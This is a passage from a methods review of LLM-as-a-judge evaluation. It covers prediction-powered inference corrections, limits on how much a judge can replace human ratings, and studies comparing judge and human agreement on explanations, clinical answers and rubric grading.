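When N is very large, only the second part matters. Suppose human and judge scores have the same variance s² and a correlation of r. The variance of their difference is then 2s²(1 − r), compared with s² for the human ratings alone, so each human rating used with the judge is worth 1 / (2(1 − r)) human ratings used alone. At a correlation of 0.8, each is worth 2.5. At 0.5, each is worth 1, so the judge doesn't help, and below 0.5 using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

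Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fix this weakness in *PPI++*. Their tuned version starts from the human mean and gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = human mean on rated outputs + λ × (judge's mean on unrated outputs − judge's mean on rated outputs)

The term in brackets indicates whether the human-rated sample was easier or harder than the rest. If the lenient judge passed 74% of the rated outputs but 70% of the others, the rated ones were probably a little better than average, and the human mean should be lowered. The best λ for that judge is 0.54, so the human mean would fall by 0.54 times the 4-point gap, or about 2.2 points. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. With the best λ and many judged outputs, each human rating gives as much precision as 1 / (1 − r²) human ratings would without the judge.

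| Correlation with human scores | Worth of a rating, plain PPI | Worth of a rating, tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 5.26 |

Analysts have to estimate λ from the rated outputs, and the estimate is unreliable when there are very few. Arawjo's open-source package evalstats, presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), therefore shrinks λ when ratings are scarce and reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. Arawjo suggests aiming for an r² of at least 0.4, at which each rating gave the precision of about 1.5 ratings in simulations, and not using a judge with an r² below 0.2. The absolute gain can still be modest. With 30 human ratings among 300 judged outputs, an r² of 0.4 gives the precision of about 47 ratings.

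### The methods compared

Applying each method to the lenient judge, with 200 human ratings and 1,000 other outputs, gives the following results. The true rate is 54.5%.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70.0% | ±2.8 points |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | 54.5% | ±10.6 points |
| Human ratings alone | 54.5% | ±6.9 points |
| Plain PPI | 54.5% | ±6.6 points |
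| Tuned PPI | 54.5% | ±5.8 points |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centered on the wrong value. Tuned PPI is the best of the other methods, though its margin would only fall to ±5.5 points even if the judge graded an unlimited number of outputs.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the three corrected estimates always come in this order for large samples, provided the judge is imperfect but better than chance. In their simulations, people rated between 20 and 200 of 2,000 outputs. Intervals from tuned PPI were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, intervals from the sensitivity–specificity correction were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI. For scores on a longer scale, learning the average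 human rating for each judge score can do better than tuned PPI, because the relation between the two may not be a straight line.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used human votes on a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair, and repeated the random split 1,000 times. For some pairs, the 90% intervals around the judges' raw win rates never contained the true rate. Tuned PPI gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide that contained it about as often as they should, while the sensitivity–specificity correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide. But by the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision. That fits their weak performance (J between 0.14 and 0.46) on a task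 where the correct verdict is one user's preference.

### Which ratings the correction can use

PPI assumes that the rated outputs are a random sample of those under study. If people rate only the outputs that look doubtful, the mean difference measures the judge's bias on those outputs and may be wrong for the rest.

The correction also has to use human ratings that were not used to tune the judge. If a developer adjusts the judge's prompt until it matches a set of human ratings and then uses the same set for the correction, the judge's errors will look smaller than they are. Song and colleagues show this problem in predicting house prices from satellite images. Reusing the training data made the confidence intervals too narrow, so they missed the true value too often.

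A calibration set from an earlier project can bias PPI if the new system has a different true pass rate. Suppose people rated outputs from a system with a true pass rate of 80%, and the lenient judge passes 84% of them, so the mean human-minus-judge difference is −4 points. If the judge passes 70% of a new system's outputs, PPI subtracts 4 points and gives 66%, although the true rate is 54.5%. The sensitivity–specificity correction gives the right answer because a judge's sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how many outputs are good. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and in their simulations it was the only one of five estimators to stay unbiased when the true pass rate differed between the calibration and test sets.

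Researchers may also want to use earlier votes to choose which comparisons to show people next. Standard PPI does not allow for this, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to rankings built from votes collected this way.

### When a judge's error rates differ between systems

Reusing a calibration set is safe only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on the new outputs, but a judge's error rates often depend on which system it is grading. For instance, one system's wrong answers may be more fluent than another's and so harder to catch.

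Suppose systems A and B both have a true pass rate of 60%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but a specificity of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, so it passes 66% of A's outputs and 74% of B's. If the evaluator uses A's error rates to correct both figures, the corrected pass rates are 60.0% for A, which is right, and 73.3% for B. The correction widens the false gap from 8 points to 13.3 because it divides the gap by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0.6 for A.

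In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) ran simulations in which the true gap between two systems was 5 points and J was 0.3 for one of them. Once the difference in J between the systems reached 0.3, correcting both with the same error rates made the estimated gap more biased than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Tuned PPI with separate human ratings for each system stayed accurate.

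Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with negative values where Qwen is estimated to be ahead.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | Tuned PPI, separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
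| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, every interval for the raw verdicts and for the shared correction lay entirely below zero, so anyone relying on either method would have confidently picked the wrong winner. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Using separate error rates in the sensitivity–specificity formula avoided the false confidence, but for one judge the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Tuned PPI estimated the direction of the difference correctly but not its size. PPI is unbiased over repeated random draws, so an unlucky split of the questions is one possible explanation.

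Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, all with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a false winner. Checking for a difference also requires human ratings for each system, which is much of the work that sharing was meant to avoid. Error rates can also vary within a system's outputs, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the correction that estimates them separately for different groups of outputs.

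A judge that agrees with people on 85% of verdicts can still overrate one system by 15 points and underrate another by 15, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Without further information, the judge's raw pass rates can reliably rank only systems that are more than 30 points apart.

Arawjo gives an example, using synthetic data, of a judge that favors longer feedback. A student adds style rules to an AI interview coach to make its feedback plainer, which also makes it shorter. A judge gives the feedback on 60 practice sessions a score out of 25, with and without the rules, and finds a difference of −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The student then rates a random 15 of the sessions under both conditions. The judge's scores agree well with the student's, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical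 scores) of 0.83. Even so, PPI changes the result to a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction works even if the student doesn't suspect the length bias. Arawjo built in a true gain of 1.5 points and a length bias that almost cancelled it, and the correction reversed the verdict in about 63% of simulated draws.

A second example uses real essays and a panel of six judges from different providers. The panel's average scores had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.66 with human ratings. The panel's scores for 860 essays showed highly significant differences in quality between four topics, but trained raters' scores for the same essays showed no significant difference. The panel had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. Arawjo repeated the test 300 times, each time correcting the panel's scores with a random draw of 30 human ratings per topic.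 The corrected test found a difference only 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. In Arawjo's simulations on five-point scales, uncorrected scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge has so little random error that even a small bias can produce a significant result.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues found that, even with the best possible correction, a judge no more capable than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human ratings needed, no matter how many outputs it grades.

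Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail scores, tuned PPI is not beaten by any unbiased method that combines judge verdicts with a random sample of human ratings and does not model how scores depend on the particular prompt. With these methods, a human rating is therefore worth at most 1 / (1 − r²) ratings used without the judge. They call a judge "no more capable" than the model it evaluates if the judge's rate of agreement with the true scores is no higher than that model's pass rate. If this holds and the agreement is at least 50%, r² cannot exceed 0.5, so a human rating is worth at most 2 ratings used without the judge.

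For example, suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right, and a judge is also right 90% of the time. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model does. At best, it fails every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. That gives an r² of 0.44, so each human rating is worth 1.8 ratings without the judge. If half the judge's mistakes are false passes and half are false fails, r² is 0.20 and each rating is worth only 1.25.

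Tests on real models agreed with the theory. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, judges had to work out the answers themselves. A rating there was worth less than 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting a judge report a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat, but the value stayed below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

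The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. A reference answer can make judging that much easier, since checking an answer against a key takes less skill than producing one. In *Beyond Case Law*, where the judge had the official answers, its agreement with people was well above the share of answers that people passed. The published figures imply an r² of 0.57, which makes each human rating worth about 2.3 ratings.

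That advantage shrinks as the systems under test improve. When a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 grades a system that is right 70% of the time, each human rating is worth about 4.6 ratings used without the judge. When the same judge grades a system that is right 97% of the time, each human rating is worth only 1.5.

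## Comparisons with human raters on the quality of explanations

A reference answer makes judging easier, but explanations often come without one. People may want an explanation to be clear or convincing, to give the true reason for a decision, or to help them act on that decision. Judges agree with people far better on some of these qualities than on others, and published results range from a correlation of about 0.2 to a kappa of 0.86.

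### Predicting one reader's reaction

The lowest figures come from questions about a particular reader's reaction. In the film study by Zhang and colleagues, 39 users each received eight recommendations with about eight short explanations apiece, roughly 2,500 explanations in total. Templates produced most of the explanations, for example by stating what percentage of people with similar tastes liked the film. The users rated from 1 to 5 whether each explanation convinced them (persuasiveness), helped them understand why the system recommended the film (transparency), matched their interests (accuracy) and satisfied them.

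Two outside annotators and six language models rated the same texts. The models saw only the film's title and the explanation, because adding information about the user didn't improve their ratings and sometimes made them worse. GPT-4, now several generations old, did best overall. The table shows how well the users' own ratings correlated with GPT-4's ratings and with the average of the two annotators' ratings.

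| Aspect | GPT-4 | Two annotators, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Transparency | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Satisfaction | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.19 |

GPT-4 matched the annotators, but its correlation of 0.21 with users' ratings is low, accounting for about 4% of the variation in those ratings. With tuned PPI, each user rating combined with GPT-4's scores would be worth only about 1.05 ratings used alone. GPT-4's lead over the annotators is also too small to rely on. Even if the 2,500 ratings were independent, the standard error of a single correlation would be about 0.02, the same size as the lead, and ratings from only 39 people are not independent.

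The annotators did best on transparency, which they could judge mainly from the text. For accuracy and satisfaction, they had to guess the film tastes of a user they didn't know. GPT-4 knew nothing about the user either but did somewhat better than the annotators on those two aspects, perhaps because its ratings reflected which kinds of explanation most people like.

These correlations cover the whole dataset, so they mix differences between explanations with differences between users. Suppose a generous user rates two explanations 4 and 5, a strict user rates two others 1 and 2, and a judge rates each user's pair 3 and 4. The judge puts each pair in the right order, so the correlation within each user is 1. Across all four explanations it is only 0.32, because the judge's scores don't reflect how generous each user is.

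Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each user's ratings and within each user–film pair (the eight or so explanations that one user saw for one film), then averaged the results at each level. The pair level matters most to a developer choosing between ways of explaining a recommendation. GPT-4's average correlation rose from 0.21 across the dataset to 0.22 within users and 0.24 within pairs, while the annotators' fell from 0.19 to 0.18 and 0.17.

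### One rated example, or several judges

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of improving these results. One was to add a single rated example to the prompt. When the example was the same user's rating of a similar explanation for another film, GPT-4's agreement with users improved on every aspect. Without such an example, GPT-4 had always agreed with users more closely within user–film pairs than across the dataset. This was no longer always true with the example, which suggests that it helped GPT-4 account for how generously each user rated.

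An example from a randomly chosen user also helped GPT-4 on most measures, though its agreement on satisfaction fell across the dataset and within users. For a smaller model, Qwen1.5-14B, such an example did not reliably improve agreement and sometimes reduced it. The user's own example helped Qwen on accuracy and satisfaction, the two aspects on which users' tastes matter most. But to use personal examples, a developer has to collect a rating from every user, which the judge was meant to avoid.

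The other approach was to average the ratings of up to five different models. On every aspect, the typical panel's correlation with users rose with panel size, and so did the worst panel's. On accuracy, however, the best panel's correlation began to fall once panels had three or more members. Two of the five models had almost no correlation with users on accuracy (0.04 and −0.01 across the dataset) and may have lowered the larger panels' correlations. Comparing the best panels also favors panels of three over the panel of five, because five models can form ten different panels of three but only one of five.

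Zhang and colleagues recommend averaging several models when nobody has tested them on the aspect being rated. Averaging protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is good, but a developer who has some user ratings can do better by leaving out the weak models.

### When readers disagree with each other

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, ran a larger comparison with newer judges. They had a language model write explanations for 989 film recommendations under 18 sets of instructions. The sets varied in whether they included the user's viewing history, the system's actual reason for its choice, a description of the reader, and the goal of making the system more transparent. Fourteen judges rated all the explanations on six questions. A total of 216 people answered the same questions about 100 explanations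 from five of the 18 sets, with about 17 people rating each explanation.

The participants barely agreed with each other, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.043 to 0.111 depending on the version. Alpha was still only 0.079 on the texts that the judges had rated most consistently, so unusually ambiguous texts were not the cause.

Averages over many people's ratings are much more reliable than one person's rating. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one person's rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k people as kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). With 17 people, the average has a reliability of 0.43 if alpha is 0.043, and 0.68 if alpha is 0.111. A researcher can therefore learn something from these ratings about how readers react on average, but very little about how any individual reader will react.

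Of the judges, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast agreed most closely with people, with an alpha of 0.446 and a Kendall's tau of 0.409. The average tau between individual participants was only 0.08 to 0.24, but this isn't directly comparable with Grok's tau because Grok was probably compared with participants' average scores.

The judges also disagreed on exact scores, but they ranked the explanations similarly, with an average tau of 0.66 between pairs of judges. Some judges were more generous than others. People's ratings of the same text varied more than the judges' did, so a panel of judges would underestimate how much readers differ.

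The table shows the average scores for the five versions that people rated.

| Information given to the writing model | Mean, people | Mean, judges | Rank, people | Rank, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, transparency goal | 3.63 | 3.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Lay reader, viewing history, transparency goal | 3.57 | 3.54 | 2 | 3 |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 | 3 | 4 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 | 4 | 1 |
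| The system's actual reason | 3.12 | 2.61 | 5 | 5 |

People and judges agreed on the lowest-rated version, but the version the judges rated highest was only fourth among people. The top four are within 0.14 points of each other for people and 0.11 for judges, so their order could easily change with new participants. These rankings support little beyond what Wardatzky and colleagues suggest, which is using judges to narrow down the options before testing the remaining ones on people.

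Training can make human raters agree much more. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, studied 300 explanations of logical inferences, fact-checking verdicts and hate-speech labels. Online workers first rated how informative and clear the explanations were, and alpha was only 0.139. The researchers then trained graduate students with examples of low, moderate and high quality and kept those who passed a test, and alpha rose to 0.721. For GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, correlations with the students' ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.89.

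This kind of training suits a question with an agreed standard, such as whether an explanation contains the relevant information. Training film viewers before asking whether a text convinced them would defeat the purpose, because the researcher wants their untrained reaction.

Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 rated explanations well only on coarse scales. Its best F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 1.00 with two quality levels to 0.58 with seven. But most of the explanations were good, so giving every one the most common label would have scored 0.91 with two levels and 0.50 with seven. Across the three datasets and two questions, GPT-3.5 scored an average of 0.11 above this baseline with two levels and 0.24 above it with seven, so its ratings on the finer scale added more information even though they were less exact.

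Rated examples had mixed effects in this study as well. Adding the most similar rated explanation to the prompt increased the typical size of GPT-3.5's errors on the seven-point scale. When GPT-3.5 instead chose the better of two explanations, the same technique improved its average F1 by about 5 points for informativeness and 15 for clarity.

### Explanations that raters can check

Agreement is much higher when raters can compare an explanation with known facts. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents examine and explain circuits, which are groups of components inside a neural network that together perform a task. They used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanation of each circuit was available. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini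 3.1 Pro, scored each agent's explanation against the correct one, and the lower score counted. Khan and colleagues combined the scores of two human raters in the same way.

| What the raters assessed | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the whole circuit's task | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Description of one component's role | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Soundness of a plan to test a hypothesis | 0.48 | 0.46 |

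For the two kinds of description, the judges' agreement with people was fairly close to people's agreement with each other. Test plans are harder to assess because many different experiments could be sound. The raters had to decide whether the proposed experiment would distinguish the agent's hypothesis from the alternatives. On test plans, the judges agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases, and Khan and colleagues decided not to use the plan score as an official measure.

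The comparison in the table slightly favours the judges because it compares their combined score with a combined human score. On a smaller set of 40 task descriptions, each judge had a kappa of 0.73 or 0.74 with each person, while the two people had a kappa of 0.96 with each other. Combining the scores on both sides raised the judge–human kappa to 0.80.

Studies in other fields show a similar pattern. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) tested explanations of how background information should change a forecast. Three language-model judges gave yes/no verdicts on 60 explanations and matched the human raters' majority verdict on 92% to 93% of them (kappa 0.81 to 0.84).

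In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), a judge scored answers from 0 to 5 by how many of the teaching points in an expert's answer they covered. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 and a linearly weighted kappa of 0.66 with an expert's scores.

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compares agreement across criteria within a single set of explanations of why computer programs had failed. A judge and 12 people agreed closely on criteria about the cause of the failure and what to do about it. They agreed less on whether the explanations were brief enough, and the people were never unanimous on that criterion. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 24 explanations, but the difference is consistent with the larger studies.

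Some of the remaining gap may come from conventions that human raters share but never write down. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) examined feedback to students who had described what a piece of code does. Human raters agreed with each other on about 80% of ratings and with the judge on about 70%. The human raters and the judge had the same rubric, but only the human raters had taken part in a session to align their ratings.

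### Explanations in medicine and law

Medical and legal explanations contain facts that raters can check, but assessing them also takes professional judgement, so the results are mixed. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), licensed physicians and a language-model judge scored notes on newly arrived patients using the same structured rubrics. On one dataset, the correlation between the judge's scores and the physicians' ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the rubric. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a less encouraging comparison by Williams and colleagues, who tested five judges against clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge matched the clinicians on only some criteria, and pooling the judges improved agreement only slightly.

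A language-model judge may identify the better explanation method even when it disagrees with experts on individual cases. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialist doctors compared pairs of explanations of a model's predictions for 50 patient episodes. The doctors' majority votes and the judge favoured the same method on all three questions. Agreement on single episodes was weaker, which the paper attributes to small differences in quality and to raters' habits, such as how readily each one declared a tie.

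There is too little evidence from law to draw a conclusion. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) studied a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. Two automatic techniques picked out the passages that seemed to drive each prediction, and a legal expert separately marked the passages that supported the court's decision. For each of ten cases, a second expert then judged whether each of the three selections supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient to reach one.

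Llama 3.1 70B, the best of three judges, had a kappa of 0.40 with the second expert on sufficiency and 0.29 on support. These values count as "fair" on published scales, but the 95% intervals were 0.05 to 0.71 for sufficiency and −0.04 to 0.60 for support. Adding the expert's assessments of other cases to the prompt lowered Llama's kappa on both questions, but raised that of another judge, Gemma 2 27B, from below zero to 0.20 on sufficiency and 0.15 on support. Only one expert made the assessments, so there is no measure of agreement between humans for comparison. All three judges were open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

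### Plausible but false explanations

High agreement with human raters doesn't help if the raters are wrong. In the study by Wardatzky and colleagues, only one of the five versions of the explanation that people rated used the system's actual reason for recommending the film, and both people and judges rated it lowest. People's favorite version came from a model that had access to neither the user's viewing history nor the system's reason for its choice. Its explanations included made-up tastes and viewing habits, but people still rated them 3.63 out of 5 on average.

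Neither group could easily tell what was invented, because the judges' prompt included three films from the user's history but not the system's reason, and the participants rated recommendations meant for someone else. Length may also explain part of the preference. The version with the actual reason was the shortest, at about one sentence, and both people and judges gave higher scores to longer texts (rank correlations of 0.46 and 0.51). Texts that were harder to read also scored higher. These results show that a high rating is poor evidence that an explanation is true, but they don't prove that people prefer false explanations.

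People gave their highest scores, 3.78 on average, when asked whether an explanation would help them notice a wrong recommendation, although invented viewing habits are unlikely to help with that. Their answers to this question also correlated with their answers to the other questions, so they may have reflected a generally good impression of the text. The judges' answers were largely unrelated to their other ratings, but the judges didn't agree with each other on this question either.

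The explanations also affected how the judges scored the recommendations themselves. On one question, the judges rated whether the film was a high-quality recommendation that fitted the user's taste. The films and viewing histories were the same for every version, yet DeepSeek V3.1's average score ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 depending on how the explanation was written. Claude Haiku 4.5's average varied least, from 1.74 to 2.55.

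Judges make similar mistakes in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, reports that judges often confuse presentation with substance and warns against treating fluent medical language as a sign of clinical competence.

Asking a judge whether an explanation is true to a model doesn't help if the judge has no way to check. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of other machine-learning models' predictions, including for how closely each explanation reflected the model's real reasoning. It compared these closeness ratings with a test that removes the inputs an explanation lists as most important and measures how much the prediction changes. The correlation was −0.13, so the ratings were almost unrelated to the test results.

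The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in GPT-5.4's ratings. The prompt named the method, so GPT-5.4 may have relied on what it had learned about each method in training. Its ratings correlated at up to 0.75 with measures of stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the inputs change slightly. But that could simply be because one method, SHAP, scored higher than another, LIME, on both the ratings and stability.

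GPT-5.4 looked much better in a comparison with 48 people. Across 32 pairings of four explanations with eight questions, its average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with theirs. Some of this agreement may only reflect that both gave higher scores on the same questions. Within single questions, the correlation ranged from −0.89 to 1.0, but with four explanations per question, chance alone could produce almost any value. The participants couldn't see inside the models either, so even perfect agreement with them on faithfulness would not have shown that the explanations were faithful.

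An explanation can also reflect a model's behaviour without convincing a human rater. In the legal study by Namazov and colleagues, the MaRC technique scored best on two tests of whether the selected passages drove the model's prediction. Yet the second expert found that in seven of the ten cases its selections neither supported nor sufficed for a finding of violation. Many of the selections were fragments without a verb or a subject. The expert was assessing legal justification, so a language-model judge that agreed with the expert would also be measuring legal justification, not whether the model had used the passages.

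A correct reference description can reveal a false claim in a plausible explanation. One of the networks studied by Khan and colleagues calculates what share of the symbols so far are the letter x. An agent correctly explained that one component computes this running share, but wrongly added that it gives extra weight to the positions containing an x. The component weights all earlier positions equally. Under the rubric, this explanation is partly correct. Without the reference, a reader would have had little reason to doubt the explanation.

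Even a true explanation can be useless to the person who receives it. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for public housing but has savings above the limit and already owns a home. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. A model explained the refusal by citing only the savings, so a family that then reduced its savings would be refused again.

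Arunkumar V used the rules, not human raters, to calculate whether a person could reverse a refusal by changing what an explanation cited. The test covered seven rule systems and 20 language models. When a refusal had several possible grounds, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason would still have left a person who acted on them refused. Judges passed nearly every explanation when the prompt asked whether its reasons were correct. When the prompt asked whether acting on the explanation would work, a strong judge's answers closely matched the calculated results.

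## Comparisons with experts on short answers and professional rubrics

Language-model judges often agree well with experts when raters can check a short answer against a reference, or when an itemised professional rubric lists the facts or steps to look for. This agreement means less when the experts disagree with each other. Kappa between experts ranges from under 0.4 on some medical criteria to almost 1 on checks of calculated values.

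### Short answers and a two-step test

For *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues collected 1,994 answers by open-weight models to questions from six datasets, ranging from reading comprehension to technical support and corporate documents. Three people scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. They had first learned a common standard by studying example gradings and passing a pilot that required 80% accuracy, and after this training they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80.

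Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first step of the test, the correlation with the people's average score. For the second, Han and colleagues calculate a judge's kappa with each person, take the average, and compare it with the people's own agreement:

z = (judge's average kappa − people's average kappa) / standard deviation of the people's kappas

A judge counts as "human-like" if z lies between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 27 judges that passed, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent.

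The nine judges that passed only the first step include GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73. These judges put the answers in roughly the right order but too often give different scores from the raters. The first step also compares the judge with the average of three people, while the second compares it with individuals.

"Human-like" therefore means only that the judge agrees with the raters about as much as they agree with each other. It may still make quite different mistakes from theirs. The cut-off is rough because Han and colleagues had only three raters and recalculated the human figures for each judge. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, although Qwen2.5 32B passed with 0.753. Widening the band to ±1.96 would have passed 33 judges, and narrowing it to ±0.5 would have passed 18.

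Han and colleagues leave open whether the super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or just miss subtleties that people argue about. Either way, the difference between these judges and people is small. If the verdicts were simply pass or fail, half the answers were good, and everyone's errors were independent, raters with a kappa of 0.80 with each other would each be wrong on about 5% of answers. A judge that was always right would reach a kappa of 0.89 with them. The top judge reached 0.81, so in this simplified case it made only slightly fewer mistakes than one rater.

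Even small models can do this kind of grading. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) took hard science and general-knowledge questions, removed the answer options, and gave judges the correct option as a reference. Recent large models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, came close to that level. The human graders also had to rely on the reference, because the questions required too much specialist knowledge to grade without it, so agreement on this task shows only that people and judges match answers to a key in the same way.

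### Physicians marking short clinical answers

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used flashcards that German medical students study for their exams. Five language models filled in the missing word or phrase on each card. Ten physicians and nine judges then marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained.

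On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' majority verdict. To get a comparable figure for humans, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, and the average kappa was 0.71. The judge therefore agreed with the majority about as well as a physician did, although its 95% interval, from 0.62 to 0.75, means its agreement could be noticeably lower. The other eight judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.62.

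These figures don't show two problems. Five of the judges had also written answers, and four of them passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The judges also rarely abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never abstained. The kappas leave out abstentions, so the human figure covers only the answers that each physician felt able to mark.

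### Partly correct answers

Agreement also depends on how many of the answers are clearly right or clearly wrong. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) studied Israeli high-school students' answers to two biology questions, one on why smoking makes exercise harder and one on why anaemia does. Both questions used the same rubric, which lists ten things a good explanation should mention. An expert marked each item as present or absent in 304 answers. A second expert, several language models and an older kind of model trained on 669 students' marked answers did the same. The language models were given ten marked examples for each rubric item.

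The table shows, for the anaemia question, on how many of the ten items each grader differed from the first expert on average.

| Items present, by the first expert's count | Second expert | Trained older model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 5.57 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 2.61 | 4.06 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 2.59 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 2.18 |

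GPT-5.2 was accurate on empty and perfect answers but got about a quarter of the items wrong on middling ones, where the second expert made few errors. Its average error was about 0.4 items on answers with none or all of the items, and about 2.5 items on answers with four to seven. A benchmark with many answers that are easy to grade can hide this weakness, and students with middling answers, who are still learning the material, would receive the least accurate marks.

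Claude Opus 4.5 credited students with more than five of the ten items when they had mentioned none. On the smoking question, with the same rubric and nearly the same reasoning, it was the most accurate of the language models, with an average error of 0.91 items. A model can therefore agree well with human raters on one question and poorly on a very similar one.

Harder items can also lower human agreement. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people checked an automated grader's verdicts on answers about earlier conversations. On a random sample, the grader's kappa with their settled verdict was 0.81, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.79. On a larger set that added other groups of requests, these figures fell to 0.71 and 0.63. The grader still looked as good as a person, although it disagreed with people more often.

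### Itemised criteria in law, finance and office work

Grading long answers can also become a bounded task if experts split it into many small yes/no questions. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 legal and financial tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion covers one point, contains all the information a grader needs, and has a weight from −10 for a severe error to +10 for an essential element.

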